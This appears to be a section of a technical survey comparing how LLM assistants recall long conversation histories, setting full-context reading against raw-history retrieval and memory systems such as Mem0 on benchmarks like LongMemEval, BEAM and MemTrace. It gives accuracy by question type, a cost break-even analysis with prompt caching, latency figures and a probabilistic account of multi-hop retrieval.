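| Benchmark | Answer model | Questions | Retrieval (%) | Full context (%) | Full context minus retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongMemEval-S | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100 | 56.0 | 70.0 | +14.0 |
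| LongMemEval-S | GPT-4o-mini | 500 | 47.2 | 49.8 | +2.6 |
| LongMemEval-S | Claude Sonnet | 300 | 44.7 | 14.0 | −30.7 |
| LongMemEval-S, about 47,000 tokens of history | Claude Sonnet | 100 | 61.0 | 38.0 | −23.0 |
| MEME | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1,188 | 43.2 | 63.2 | +20.0 |
| MEME | GPT-4o-mini | 1,188 | 39.3 | 29.3 | −10.0 |

Full context clearly outperforms retrieval with Gemini, retrieval clearly outperforms full context with Sonnet, and the two are not significantly different with GPT-4o-mini (p = 0.34). A study that tested only one of these models would therefore have reached a different conclusion depending on which one it used.

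Gemini answered only the first 100 questions, which cover two of the six types. The mix of questions probably doesn't explain its lead, because GPT-4o-mini scored about the same with full context and with retrieval on 88 of those questions.

With the full history in its prompt, Claude Sonnet failed mostly by refusing to answer. On 188 of the 300 questions it replied that it could not see the information, although the information was in the prompt. It answered 42 questions correctly and got about 70 wrong in other ways. One question asked for the name of a Spotify playlist the user had made. Sonnet answered correctly from the retrieved passages, but with the full history it said it had no information about playlists. On questions about preferences it seldom refused (7%), but 83% of its answers were wrong.

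Wang calls this a failure of attention that grows with length, and cites as support that shortening the history cut refusals from 63% to 41% and raised accuracy from 14% to 38%. But the full-history results cover 300 questions and the shortened-history results cover only the first 100, which are easier, since Sonnet's retrieval score on them was 16 points higher. The gap to retrieval is a fairer comparison, and it narrowed only from 30.7 points to 23.0. Shortening a history can also remove the evidence needed to answer, in which case a refusal is correct.

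Sonnet's result is a poor guide to how other Claude models perform. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 79.0% with the full history on the *MemOps* benchmark (July 2026), where the seven models tested this way ranged from 66.3% to 80.8%. Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 scored above 94% on LongMemEval itself. Wang's prompt may also have made refusals more likely, and the experiment did not test other prompts.

Newer models are not always better at reading a history. In *MemUse* (2026), which asks direct questions about 73 histories, GPT-4.1-mini scored 78.8% with the full history in the prompt, GPT-5.5 scored 82.9% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 72.3%. For all three models, the score varied by 33 or 34 points depending on how much history and memory the model received.

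The reversal also appears when the history includes pictures, audio and video. In *OmniMemBench* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 75.0% on 1,453 questions after reading histories of up to 128,000 tokens, against 59.4% for simple retrieval. Two Qwen3.5-Omni models that read the same histories scored below retrieval.

### Longer histories

All these comparisons hold the length of the history roughly fixed, but a real user's history starts empty and grows. Pakhomov, Nijkamp and Xiong (2025), in *ConvoMem Benchmark*, varied the length from 2 to 300 conversations. Salesforce published the benchmark in November 2025. Its 75,336 questions about invented office workers cover facts the user stated, facts the assistant stated, facts that changed, preferences, missing information, and implicit connections, where an earlier remark should affect a later reply. For example, an assistant should not suggest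 a hike to a user who mentioned a broken ankle a week earlier.

The evidence for a question is in one to six messages, each in a different conversation. The team considers it a flaw of LongMemEval that a system can spot the evidence by its style, so they generated the evidence conversations and the filler with the same process. They checked every question with several small models. Each model had to answer correctly at least twice in a row when given only the evidence, and had to fail without it. Fewer than 5% of the generated questions passed all the checks.

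Full-context accuracy started at 82% and fell to about 65% at 300 conversations, apparently with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the answer model. The paper's headline comparison, for histories under 150 conversations, is 70–82% for full context against 30–45% for Mem0, but the Mem0 range is for preference questions. On facts the user stated, Mem0 started at 77.5% and full context at 94.7%, and the gap stayed between 15 and 25 points. Mem0 did worst when the evidence was scattered. At 300 conversations, it scored 61% on questions with one piece of evidence and 25% on those with six, while full context scored about 83% on both.

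Mem0 was the only ready-made memory system in the comparison, and the paper has no raw-history retrieval baseline. Mem0 did worse than full context, but the gap between full context and a plain search of the raw history might have been much smaller.

Accuracy also rose with stronger answer models, but the gain from Flash to Pro was smaller than the gain from Flash Lite to Flash. At 300 conversations, accuracy on questions with six pieces of evidence was 52.2% with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, 83.4% with Flash and 89.4% with Pro. Pro cost 3.7 times as much per answer as Flash.

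Pakhomov and colleagues recommend changing method as the history grows:

- **Up to about 30 conversations:** full context.
- **30 to 150:** full context still works, but the cost starts to matter.
- **150 to 300:** block extraction, in which a model reads the history in blocks of ten conversations and passes the relevant parts to the answer model.
- **Beyond 300:** a retrieval-based memory such as Mem0.

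The paper's advice on when to switch from full context to Mem0 is based on cost and response time, since full context was more accurate at every length tested. At 300 conversations, a full-context answer cost about $0.09 and took 23 seconds, against roughly $0.001 and 3 to 7 seconds for Mem0. Mem0 was already faster after 10 to 20 conversations. The paper is inconsistent about where to switch, since it elsewhere calls Mem0 the default choice beyond 50 to 100 conversations.

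Block extraction does not always beat full context. With Flash at 300 conversations, it scored 70.8% against 63.5% for full context on implicit connections with one piece of evidence, but 57.7% against 65.5% on those with two. Combining evidence from different blocks is evidently harder than finding it in one.

BEAM, whose smallest version appeared in the controlled experiments, has conversations of up to ten million tokens. The benchmark, presented in *Beyond a Million Tokens* (Tavakoli, Salemi and colleagues, 2025), contains 100 conversations with 20 questions each. For each conversation, a language model plans a storyline for one invented user, and further model calls write the user's messages and the assistant's replies from that plan. A single plan cannot fill ten million tokens, so each of the longest conversations follows ten linked plans. Because a BEAM conversation follows one user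 throughout, it contains no chats from other people, unlike a LongMemEval history, and its irrelevant parts resemble the relevant ones.

The team ran Qwen2.5-32B, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4.1-nano. None of the four could hold ten million tokens, so at that length each received only the latest part of the history that fitted. The first two rows below average the four models' results, and the remaining rows come from the Alibaba tests.

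| Method | Answer model | 100K tokens (%) | 500K (%) | 1M (%) | 10M (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full context, 2025 | Average of four | 25.0 | 23.4 | 21.1 | 11.7 |
| Retrieval of five turn pairs, 2025 | Average of four | 29.5 | 30.1 | 29.1 | 22.4 |
| Full context, up to 1M tokens, 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 82.2 | 73.6 | 54.8 | 20.5 |
| Full context, up to 256K tokens, 2026 | Qwen, 27B | 76.3 | 43.7 | 40.8 | 23.1 |
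| Memory software, 2026 | Qwen, 27B | 78.0 | 71.4 | 74.0 | 65.5 |
| Mem0's published scores | Not named | | | 64.1 | 48.6 |

The 2025 and 2026 rows are not comparable. The Alibaba team followed Mem0's protocol, and changes to BEAM's judge can shift BEAM scores, so better models account for only part of the difference.

Within each set of rows, longer histories lower scores in two ways. Scores can fall while the whole history still fits in the model's context. Claude Opus 5 lost nearly nine points between 100,000 and 500,000 tokens, although its limit was a million. Scores also fall when part of the history must be left out. The Qwen model lost 33 points over the same interval because its limit of 256,000 tokens excluded about half of the longer history.

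When the conversation was ten million tokens long, Opus could read a tenth of it and Qwen about a fortieth, yet they scored about the same. Much of the remaining score at that length may not reflect memory. Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 12.2%, and 7.5 of those points came from the one question type, out of ten, where the correct answer is that the information is missing.

In the 2025 tests, retrieval scored near 30% on histories of up to a million tokens and 22% on longer ones. LIGHT, the memory system that Tavakoli's team proposed, scored one to four points above retrieval in 15 of 16 settings, but it also gave the answer model recent turns and a running set of notes.

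The Alibaba memory software raised the average score of four Qwen models by only 0.9 points at 100,000 tokens, but by 26 points at 500,000, 30 at one million and 38 at ten million. These gains come from access to text that the full-context runs had to discard. The software stores the original dialogue as well as summaries and profiles, and the team did not test plain retrieval on its own, so the gains can't be attributed to explicit memory.

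### Counting tokens

Even when the whole history fits, reading it again for every question is expensive. An explicit-memory system pays once to build its store and then pays much less per question. Suppose it uses *C* tokens to build the store and *m* tokens to answer each question, while full context uses *f* tokens per question. After *n* questions, the two totals are

Memory system: C + n × m

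Full context: n × f

The totals are equal at the break-even number of questions,

n* = C / (f − m)

and the memory system uses fewer tokens from the next whole question on. If *m* is as large as *f*, it never catches up. The same formula compares a memory system with raw-history retrieval, which needs no language-model calls to build its index.

Zhou and colleagues measured these quantities on LongMemEval-S with Qwen3-30B-A3B. Full context used 95,700 tokens per question, and retrieving ten turns used 1,800. The last two columns give the first question at which each memory system becomes cheaper.

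| System | Tokens to build | Minutes to build | Tokens per question | Cheaper than full context from question | Cheaper than retrieval from question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightMem | 113,900 | 6 | 700 | 2 | 104 |
| MemoryBank | 134,100 | 8 | 3,200 | 2 | Never |
| SimpleMem | 297,700 | 24 | 14,500 | 4 | Never |
| Mem0 | 697,600 | 42 | 7,000 | 8 | Never |
| HyperMem | 1,802,700 | 88 | 9,200 | 21 | Never |
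| A-Mem | 2,718,400 | 215 | 15,800 | 35 | Never |

For Mem0, the calculation is 697,600 / (95,700 − 7,000), or 7.9. The denominator is negative against retrieval, because Mem0 gives the answer model about four times as much text. LightMem is the only system that can recover its construction cost against retrieval, but it takes about a hundred questions about the same history to do so, and it scored 14 points lower than retrieval in that comparison.

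These numbers depend on the benchmark. On BEAM-100K, Mem0 used 600 tokens per question and retrieval of ten turns used 3,900, so Mem0 would break even with retrieval after about 196 questions. Retrieving only the user's turns used 1,700 tokens with almost the same accuracy, which would raise the break-even point to about 590 questions.

The formula also assumes that every question arrives after the history is complete. Real users ask questions along the way, when the history is shorter. If the questions are spread evenly as the history grows, full context reads about half as many tokens per question on average, or 47,850, and Mem0's break-even rises from 8 questions to 18.

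### Prices and cached prompts

Token prices vary. Output tokens cost more than input tokens, and a cheap model can build the memory store while a better one answers. Providers also discount text that a model has recently processed. OpenAI charges 10% of the normal price for the opening part of a GPT-5 prompt if it matches the start of a recent one. This discount helps the full-context baseline most, because its prompts are nearly identical from one question to the next.

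Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit built this discount into their comparison. They ran Mem0 with GPT-5-nano extracting the facts and GPT-5-mini answering, and compared it with GPT-5-mini reading the full history. For a LongMemEval history averaging 101,601 tokens, the costs were

- about $0.0437 to build the Mem0 store, and $0.0013 for each question
- $0.0265 for the first full-context question, and $0.0036 for each later one with the discount

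Because the first full-context question has a different price *F* from the later ones, *c*, the break-even formula changes to

n* = (C − F + c) / (c − m)

With unrounded costs, this gives a break-even point of about 9.1 questions, so Mem0 becomes cheaper at the tenth. Without the caching discount, every full-context question costs $0.0265, and Mem0 is cheaper from the second question.

The break-even point changes little as the history grows. In the same paper, Mem0 becomes cheaper at question 13 for a history of 30,000 tokens, question 10 for 100,000, and question 9 for both 200,000 and 500,000. The build cost and the cost of a cached question both grow in proportion to the history, so their ratio approaches a constant. At these prices the formula approaches 8.2, so the break-even point stays at question 9 for even longer histories.

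The ten-question figure holds only if the prompt is still cached for every later question. Providers keep cached prompts for a limited time, so the figure fits a user who asks all ten questions in one sitting. A user who comes back every few days would often pay the full price again, so their break-even point is closer to two questions than to ten.

The build cost is just as uncertain. Using a newer version of Mem0, Wang measured more than $0.50 per LongMemEval history in a pilot of five, over ten times the earlier figure. At $0.50, the formulas give a break-even of 20 questions without caching and about 210 with it. Indexing the raw passages cost Wang about one cent.

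The break-even also treats a wrong answer as worth as much as a right one. On LongMemEval, full context with GPT-5-mini scored 82.4% and Mem0 49.0%. Dividing each total by the number of correct answers gives

Cost per correct answer = total cost after n questions / (n × accuracy)

By this measure, Mem0 does not become cheaper until question 37, even with caching. The accuracy gap on LoCoMo was similar, with 92.85% for full context and 57.68% for Mem0. On PersonaMem-v2 the scores were 69.75% and 62.48%, so using Mem0 to save money there would lose fewer correct answers. Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit note that their results apply to Mem0's flat list of facts, and that systems with more structure might keep more detail.

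In one example, Mem0 had stored an interest in art-themed trips but not the dates of two museum visits, so it answered that zero days had passed between them instead of seven. In another, it kept "yoga twice a week" after the user had gone up to three times.

### Waiting time

Building a memory store also takes time, which token counts don't measure. Bao and colleagues fed one BEAM conversation of 1,710 messages and nearly a million tokens into six systems, one message after another. Raw-history retrieval took 20 minutes, or about 0.7 seconds per message. The next fastest, MemOS, took 3.25 hours, and Memora took 27 hours, or 57 seconds per message. An assistant can do this work between messages, so a minute per message is tolerable for one user who types slowly, but the provider still has to pay for the computation across all its users.

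The order can change at question time. On 110 MEME questions, Bao's retrieval pipeline spent 256 seconds searching, partly because of its reranker, while Mem0 spent 118. In Zhou's LongMemEval-S runs, an answer took 1.1 seconds from ten retrieved turns, 8.7 seconds from the full context, and 9.1 seconds with SimpleMem, which plans its searches.

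## Why gains differ between single-hop and multi-hop questions

How much accuracy a memory system gains or loses depends heavily on the type of question. In Wang's LongMemEval-S runs with GPT-4o-mini, the same retrieval pipeline correctly answered 87.1% of questions about something the user had said in one session, but only 35.3% of questions that combine facts from several sessions.

### Finding every passage

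A single-hop question needs one passage. A multi-hop question needs several, and it usually fails if the search misses any of them. Suppose the search finds each needed passage with probability *r*, and each find is independent of the others. It then finds all *k* passages with probability *r^k*. The answer model still has to combine them correctly, which it does with some probability *c*, so

Accuracy ≈ r^k × c

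The table leaves *c* out and shows the effect of *k* alone.

| Passages needed | All found at r = 0.9 | Gain when r rises from 0.8 to 0.9 | Gain when r rises from 0.4 to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | +10 points | +10 points |
| 2 | 81% | +17 | +9 |
| 3 | 73% | +22 | +6 |
| 4 | 66% | +25 | +4 |

A better search therefore helps multi-hop questions more than single-hop ones if the search was already good, and less if it was poor. If a search finds each needed passage only half the time, it will almost always miss at least one when a question needs four. Trajectory questions, which Long and colleagues built MemTrace to test, can need even more passages (a larger *k*), because every earlier value of the fact counts as evidence.

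Wang's swap of embedding models fits this account. Replacing MiniLM with text-embedding-3-small added 11.4 points on single-session user facts and 11.3 points on multi-session questions, but it multiplied the first score by 1.15 and the second by 1.47. The factor *c* cancels when the new score is divided by the old one, so the formula gives an expected ratio of 1.15^k for multi-session questions. That is 1.32 for two passages and 1.52 for three, and the observed 1.47 lies between them.

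LoCoMo allows a cruder check. If a typical multi-hop question needs two facts, the multi-hop score should be close to the square of the single-hop score. The scores here were obtained with GPT-4o-mini and come from Bao and colleagues, who copied some of them from earlier papers.

| Method | Single-hop (%) | Single-hop squared (%) | Multi-hop (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAW-RAG | 94.6 | 89.4 | 85.9 |
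| EverMemOS | 91.1 | 83.0 | 86.2 |
| Memora | 87.1 | 75.8 | 69.5 |
| SimpleMem | 86.0 | 74.0 | 74.9 |
| Full context | 83.0 | 68.9 | 66.8 |
| MemOS | 81.1 | 65.8 | 67.5 |
| A-Mem | 66.8 | 44.7 | 52.1 |

Leaving out Mem0, whose labels are probably swapped, the square of the single-hop score is within five points of the multi-hop score for nine of the 13 methods in that comparison. Weak systems tend to score higher than the square predicts, perhaps because a lenient judge accepts half of a two-part answer. The rule also works for full context, which involves no search. The model evidently has some chance of overlooking each fact even when it is given the whole conversation, so its chances of finding each fact multiply there too.

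### When the finds are not independent

Search errors tend to cluster in certain questions. Lee, Maharana and colleagues (2025), in *REALTALK*, collected three weeks of real messages between pairs of people, along with questions about them. *Where Did the Evidence Go?* (2026) traces the 327 messages needed to answer 108 of the multi-hop questions, about three per question. Its search found 217 of them, or 66%. If the search found each message independently, it would find both messages for a two-message question 44% of the time, and all three for a three-message question 29% of the time. It actually found every message needed for 63 of the 108 questions, or 58%. If both counts describe the same search, the misses fall mostly on a minority of hard questions, and assuming independence underestimates how often the search finds all the evidence.

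Cutting the results to ten passages to fit the context budget then removed at least one needed message for more than a third of those 63 questions. Only about 40 of the 108 questions reached the answer model with all the needed messages.

A search that ranks each passage by its similarity to the question may also fill the budget with several passages about one fact and leave out another that the question needs. *Causal Memory Policy* (2026) compares two remedies. A reranker improved the share of evidence found by 10% on LongMemEval and by at most 33% on two other sets of multi-step questions. A selector that accounted for the passages already chosen improved it by 95%. That figure is probably an upper limit, since the paper uses the selector to measure how much improvement is possible.

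A practical version of the idea produces a smaller but still substantial gain. *Recall What Is Missing* (2026) raised GPT-4o-mini's LoCoMo score from 79.7% to 87.9% on single-hop questions and from 63.1% to 75.9% on multi-hop ones by choosing memories that complement one another from the same pool of candidates. Squaring the single-hop scores gives 63.5% and 77.3%, close to the multi-hop scores, so the larger multi-hop gain is about what the formula predicts for a general improvement in search.

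Sometimes a system can identify the second passage only after reading the first. The invented user's question "Which job took me to my sister's city?" does not mention York. The sister's city is given only in the January session, and until the system has read that session, it has no reason to choose the brewery job over the dairy job. In *MOSAIC* (2026), a benchmark whose histories include images and sound, accuracy on such bridge questions fell from 79.0% with the evidence supplied to 50.7% with the full system. Across the benchmark, the system delivered 74.2% of the needed facts, but it delivered every needed fact for only 46.4% of questions.

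Repeated searching is the obvious remedy, but how much it helps depends on the benchmark. *Learning to Retrieve Missing Evidence for Long-Term Memory QA* (2026) compares two planners, models that decide what to search for next. On LongMemEval-S, their scores differed by 29.5 points on multi-session questions, the largest gap for any question type, and by 21.4 points on questions about user facts from a single session. On LoCoMo, their scores differed by no more than 1.5 points in any category.

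In *Entity-Collision* (2026), the top-ranked memory was relevant for 89.5% of LongMemEval-S multi-session questions. This common measure of search quality doesn't show whether the search found every fact needed for an answer. A search could score 100% while finding only one of three needed facts for each question.

### Combining the facts

Even perfect search leaves the factor *c*. On MEME, the benchmark of changing facts, Bao and colleagues handed three answer models the evidence directly.

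| Answer model | Exact recall of one fact (%) | Aggregating several facts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 98 | 47 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 97 | 56 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 99 | 63 |

Wang's results imply a similar *c* for GPT-4o-mini. If *r* is roughly 0.87, the search should find both of two passages 76% of the time and all of three 66% of the time. A multi-session score of 35.3% then gives a *c* of about a half. This also explains why giving the model the whole history raised its score only to 36.8%.

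*SAGE* (2026), which describes a graph-based memory system, gives a clear example of such a failure. The system had retrieved all the evidence for a question whose answer was 17 + 5 + 1 = 23, but the model miscounted the short stories and answered 24. Such cases were a small share of that system's errors, though, since missing evidence accounted for 24 of its 28 wrong multi-session answers.

Some multi-hop questions also have bad reference answers, which lowers the apparent value of *c* for every system. *Causal Memory Policy* reports that eight of 51 LongMemEval questions with several pieces of evidence have reference answers that the marked evidence doesn't support. In one, the amounts add up to $850, but the reference answer is $5,850.

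### What extracting facts changes

Suppose a system replaces the conversation with extracted facts. Its extractor keeps each needed fact with probability *s*, and its search finds a stored fact with probability *r_f*, against *r* for a raw passage. If the answer model reads both equally well, extraction wins whenever

s × r_f > r

The number of facts, *k*, has dropped out, so on this account extraction would either help every type of question or hurt every type, with a larger effect when *k* is large. For extraction to help multi-hop questions and hurt single-hop ones, something else has to change with *k*.

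One possible reason for the difference is the context budget. In the LightMem study, about 330 tokens held either three raw messages or six extracted entries. Three messages are enough for a single-hop question but not for one that needs four. Another possible reason is *c*, because short statements in a uniform format are easier to compare and add up than remarks buried in chats about other things.

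In 2024, Wu and colleagues tested memory formats on LongMemEval-M, the version with 500 sessions. Replacing the stored conversation with extracted summaries or facts lowered overall accuracy because details were lost, but extracted facts consistently improved accuracy on multi-session questions. They suggest that extraction puts the same kind of information from every session into one simple format, which makes it easier to find and read.

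The contrast is starker on MEME, where Bao and colleagues tested all the systems with the same procedure. EMem, the system from *A Simple Yet Strong Baseline*, stores descriptions of events. With GPT-4o-mini, it answered 48% of exact-recall questions correctly against 97% for RAW-RAG, and 36% of aggregation questions against 19%. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, EMem scored 48% against RAW-RAG's 100% on exact recall, and 36% against 21% on aggregation. Extraction doesn't always bring this advantage, though. Mem0 scored 5% on aggregation with GPT-4o-mini and 13% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, below RAW-RAG both times.

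The loss of detail is easiest to measure when search is not involved. Zhou and colleagues traced the evidence for each BEAM-100K question to the entries each system had made from it, and gave those entries to Qwen3-30B-A3B.

| Stored text | Stated details (%) | Multi-session (%) | Knowledge-update (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw turns | 88.9 | 75.8 | 72.5 |
| MemoryBank | 88.5 | 82.3 | 71.2 |
| A-Mem | 88.2 | 82.1 | 72.5 |
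| LightMem | 75.6 | 75.5 | 53.8 |
| SimpleMem | 71.5 | 63.0 | 41.2 |
| Mem0 | 71.2 | 44.8 | 32.5 |
| HyperMem | 47.9 | 52.7 | 37.5 |

MemoryBank and A-Mem keep the original wording and add summaries or notes. They do about as well as raw turns on questions about stated details and score about six points higher on multi-session questions, which is some evidence that the additions help combine facts. But six points is only two or three of the 40 questions per type, and MemoryBank's summaries also give the answer model extra text, which may explain some of its gain.

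The other four systems store mostly rewritten text, and all of them lose heavily on details and updates. Three of them lose less on multi-session questions than on details, in line with Wu's finding. Mem0 loses more on multi-session questions (31 points) than on details (18 points), but its losses are probably overstated because the model that wrote these memories didn't suit it well.

Other experiments that remove search also show that details are lost. *ContextFact* (2026) gave Qwen3.5-27B the entire contents of each of seven memory stores, and all seven scored below the full conversation on LoCoMo's single-hop questions. Wang's condition with self-written notes, limited to 4,096 tokens, got 58.6% on single-session user facts and answered only one of 30 multi-session questions correctly.

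Extraction can also keep the values but lose the links between them. Bao and colleagues examined MEME questions about facts that change or depend on other facts, counting only those for which the retrieved text contained the right values. The text also included the order or dependencies needed to work out the answer in 62% of these cases for RAW-RAG, 48% for Mem0 and 10% for MemU, a memory system that did poorly overall.

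*REALTALK* is the usual citation for the claim that summaries damage multi-hop reasoning in particular. Lee and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o either the full conversation or a list of its events written by human annotators, and the paper reports that the event lists cut multi-hop performance by 41–46%. These are relative falls in word-overlap F1, which dropped 12 points with GPT-4o-mini (0.301 to 0.177) and 16 points with GPT-4o (0.348 to 0.186). Multi-hop accuracy, as scored by a judge, roughly halved, from 52.8% to 25.3% with GPT-4o-mini and from 51.9% to 26.6% with GPT-4o.

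Accuracy fell on the other question types too. With GPT-4o, it dropped 27 points on questions that need common sense, 25 on multi-hop questions and 24 on temporal questions. The benchmark has no single-hop questions for comparison. The experiment is good evidence that even event lists written by people leave out a great deal, but weaker evidence that accuracy falls most on multi-hop questions.

A system can avoid much of this trade-off by using the facts only for search. Wu and colleagues added extracted facts to the search key of each round but still gave the answer model the original text. The share of evidence found in the top ten results rose from 69.2% to 78.4%, and GPT-4o's accuracy on LongMemEval-M rose from 67.0% to 72.0%. Keys containing only the facts performed worse than keys containing only the original text.

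### Scores by question type

Wang's scores by type, all with GPT-4o-mini, compare retrieval with full context on LongMemEval-S.

| Question type | Questions | Retrieval, MiniLM (%) | Retrieval, text-embedding-3-small (%) | Full context (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-session, user's facts | 70 | 75.7 | 87.1 | 70.0 |
| Single-session, assistant's statements | 56 | 89.3 | 83.9 | 80.4 |
| Multi-session | 133 | 24.1 | 35.3 | 36.8 |
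| Knowledge-update | 78 | 62.8 | 62.8 | 71.8 |

Retrieval does better than full context when one passage holds the answer, as expected, because the model doesn't have to search 115,000 tokens. On multi-session questions, full context answers 17 more questions correctly than retrieval with the weaker embedding model but only two more than retrieval with the stronger one, so most of its apparent advantage came from poor retrieval.

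On the questions where Wang could run Mem0, it did about as well as the stronger retrieval baseline. Each answered 60 of 68 questions about the user's facts, while Mem0 answered four of 20 multi-session questions and the baseline answered five.

The next table compares raw-history retrieval with explicit memory on LongMemEval-S. Zhou and colleagues used Qwen3-30B-A3B with a budget of 1,000 tokens. For each question type, they took the best of three raw-history baselines and the best of six memory systems. Bao and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini and ran RAW-RAG with two sets of search models.

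| Question type | Best raw retrieval, Zhou (%) | Best memory system, Zhou (%) | RAW-RAG, OpenAI and Cohere search models (%) | RAW-RAG, Qwen3 search models (%) | Best rival memory system, Bao (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-session, user's facts | 98.4 | 90.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 | Memora, 98.6 |
| Multi-session | 74.4 | 69.4 | 77.7 | 79.2 | EMem, 82.1 |
| Knowledge-update | 88.9 | 79.2 | 91.0 | 92.3 | Memora, 97.4 |
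| Temporal | 69.3 | 68.5 | 81.5 | 90.0 | Memora, 89.5 |

In Zhou's results, raw retrieval leads by 7.8 points on user facts, 5.0 on multi-session questions and 9.7 on updates. These margins amount to five, six and seven questions, so no single one is reliable. But the comparison takes the best of six explicit-memory systems and the best of three baselines for each question type. This gives explicit memory more chances to score well by luck, yet it came second on all four types. On BEAM-100K, raw retrieval also led by 10.1 points on multi-session questions and 2.4 on updates, while the two approaches were level on stated details, at 62.9% and 62.8%.

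The strongest cases for explicit memory are in the last column. Memora leads on updates by about five questions out of 78, or four with the Qwen3 search models. EMem's score comes from a smaller set that leaves out the 30 abstention questions. RAW-RAG scores 76.3% or 78.8% on the same multi-session questions, so EMem leads by 5.8 or 3.3 points, between four and seven questions out of 121. The Memora and EMem scores are copied from their own papers. Both systems still lead on question types that explicit memory ought to help, but they do worse on questions about what the assistant had said, where Memora scored 78.6% and EMem 82.1%, against 98.2% for RAW-RAG with the OpenAI and Cohere models.

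Some of these patterns hold across models. Raw retrieval is first or tied for first on single facts in all three studies, and nearly every method does worse on multi-session questions than on single-session facts. The size of that drop depends mainly on the answer model and the search. Retrieval with GPT-4o-mini scored 52 points lower on multi-session questions than on user facts in Wang's tests, while RAW-RAG with GPT-4.1-mini scored about 22 points lower.

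Knowledge-update results are the least stable. Wang found full context nine points ahead of retrieval and argued that a model needs to see all the conflicting values to tell which is newest. But full context with GPT-4.1-mini scored 76.9% on the same question type, 14 points below RAW-RAG, whose 15 reranked windows usually include both the old and new values. Full context's lead in Wang's results, seven questions out of 78, is probably because the search missed the newer value or a weaker model had trouble choosing between the two.

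### Questions about dates

Like multi-hop questions, temporal questions can need several passages, and they can then need a calculation. RAW-RAG scored 81.5% on them in the run with the OpenAI and Cohere search models and 90.0% in the run with the Qwen3 ones, against Memora's 89.5%. The two runs also used different procedures for generating and marking answers, so better search may explain only part of the rise. Dates can also improve the search directly. Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o turn phrases such as "last weekend" into a range of dates and restricted the search to that range. For rounds indexed with extracted facts, this raised the share of evidence in the top ten results from 55.0% to 72.2%. When Llama 3.1 8B chose the range, the share rose only to 57.0%, because the small model often got the dates wrong.

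A model can still fail on temporal questions after it finds the dated passages. In *Learning to Retrieve Missing Evidence*, single-hop recall scored higher than temporal questions. Temporal accuracy on LongMemEval-S stayed at 39.3% even though the dates were visible, because the model still had to put them in order and do the arithmetic.

A finding about dates may also explain a well-known claim about multi-hop questions. Terranova, Ross and Birch (2025) conclude in *Evaluating Long-Term Memory for Long-Context Question Answering* that simple retrieval is best at multi-hop reasoning on LoCoMo. Their table supports this only for GPT-4o mini, where plain retrieval had an F1 of 31.8, against 19.9 for full context and 25.7 for A-Mem. With Llama 3.2 3B, full context did far better than retrieval (27.1 against 8.2), and with Qwen2.5 7B, A-Mem beat retrieval.

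The column labels are probably wrong too. Among the answerable categories, GPT-4o mini scores highest on "open-domain" questions and lowest on "temporal" ones, which makes sense if the names follow LoCoMo's category numbers in the wrong order. In that case, the "multi-hop" column contains questions about dates. Retrieval would have an advantage on those because Terranova and colleagues attached a date to every retrieved message, while the full conversation gave the date only once, at the start of each session. The real multi-hop scores would then be in the "single-hop" column, where GPT-4o mini got 30.0 with retrieval and 31.8 with full context.

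## Questions about change over time and about facts never mentioned

One or two dated passages are usually enough to answer a question about a date. A trajectory question, such as "How has my work changed this year?", needs every value the fact has had. LoCoMo and LongMemEval have no such questions, so the evidence comes mainly from three benchmarks of 2026: MemTrace, MEME and MemOps. (Wu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LongMemEval-V2*, use "trajectory" for the log of a web agent's actions, which is a different subject.)

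### One fact, three questions, eight checkpoints

Most benchmarks include only one question about each fact. MemTrace, which Long and colleagues published in June 2026, tests each fact repeatedly, with questions about its current state, an earlier state (such as the invented user's "What was my job in the spring?") and how it changed over time.

The team repeats these questions at eight checkpoints as the history grows. At each checkpoint, the system has seen only the earlier sessions, and the team asks only about facts that have already come up. The team placed some checkpoints around the dates when facts change, to compare answers before and after.

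MemTrace takes 835 facts from the histories of 20 users in HaluMem, the benchmark with many changed facts. Of these, 348 are static, 213 change, 74 are preferences, and 200 are decoys for questions about unmentioned facts and questions with a false premise. These facts yield 15,422 questions, and the 13 systems gave about 200,000 answers, which GPT-4o marked. Three systems are models that read the full context. For the other ten, GPT-4o-mini wrote the answer from what the system retrieved.

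The table gives accuracy for nine of the systems. "Early" is the average of the first two checkpoints, and "late" is the average of the last two.

| System | Current state, early → late (%) | Earlier state, early → late (%) | Trajectory, early → late (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full context, Qwen3.5-35B | 68.8 → 32.7 | 66.2 → 44.2 | 49.0 → 6.7 |
| Full context, GPT-5-nano | 67.8 → 34.8 | 62.4 → 41.9 | 38.4 → 6.5 |
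| Full context, Gemini-3-Flash | 66.0 → 39.7 | 59.6 → 47.1 | 31.5 → 11.0 |
| Retrieval, HippoRAG-v2 (graph) | 69.7 → 45.4 | 67.6 → 50.9 | 33.0 → 13.4 |
| Retrieval, text-embedding-3-small | 65.7 → 43.4 | 59.3 → 47.5 | 19.7 → 9.4 |
| Retrieval, Qwen3-Embedding | 61.2 → 41.1 | 59.2 → 48.2 | 15.7 → 8.6 |
| Mem-T | 58.9 → 40.4 | 59.8 → 47.3 | 47.2 → 19.8 |
| SimpleMem | 60.4 → 43.8 | 58.0 → 44.8 | 40.1 → 17.3 |
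| Mem0 | 50.1 → 31.5 | 37.5 → 29.7 | 9.6 → 8.2 |

Early in the history, full-context models answer 31.5% to 49.0% of trajectory questions correctly, compared with 15.7% to 33.0% for the retrieval systems. Late in the history, the full-context models' accuracy falls to between 6.5% and 11.0%. The best late score on trajectory questions is Mem-T's 19.8%, less than half the best late score on current-state questions (45.4%).

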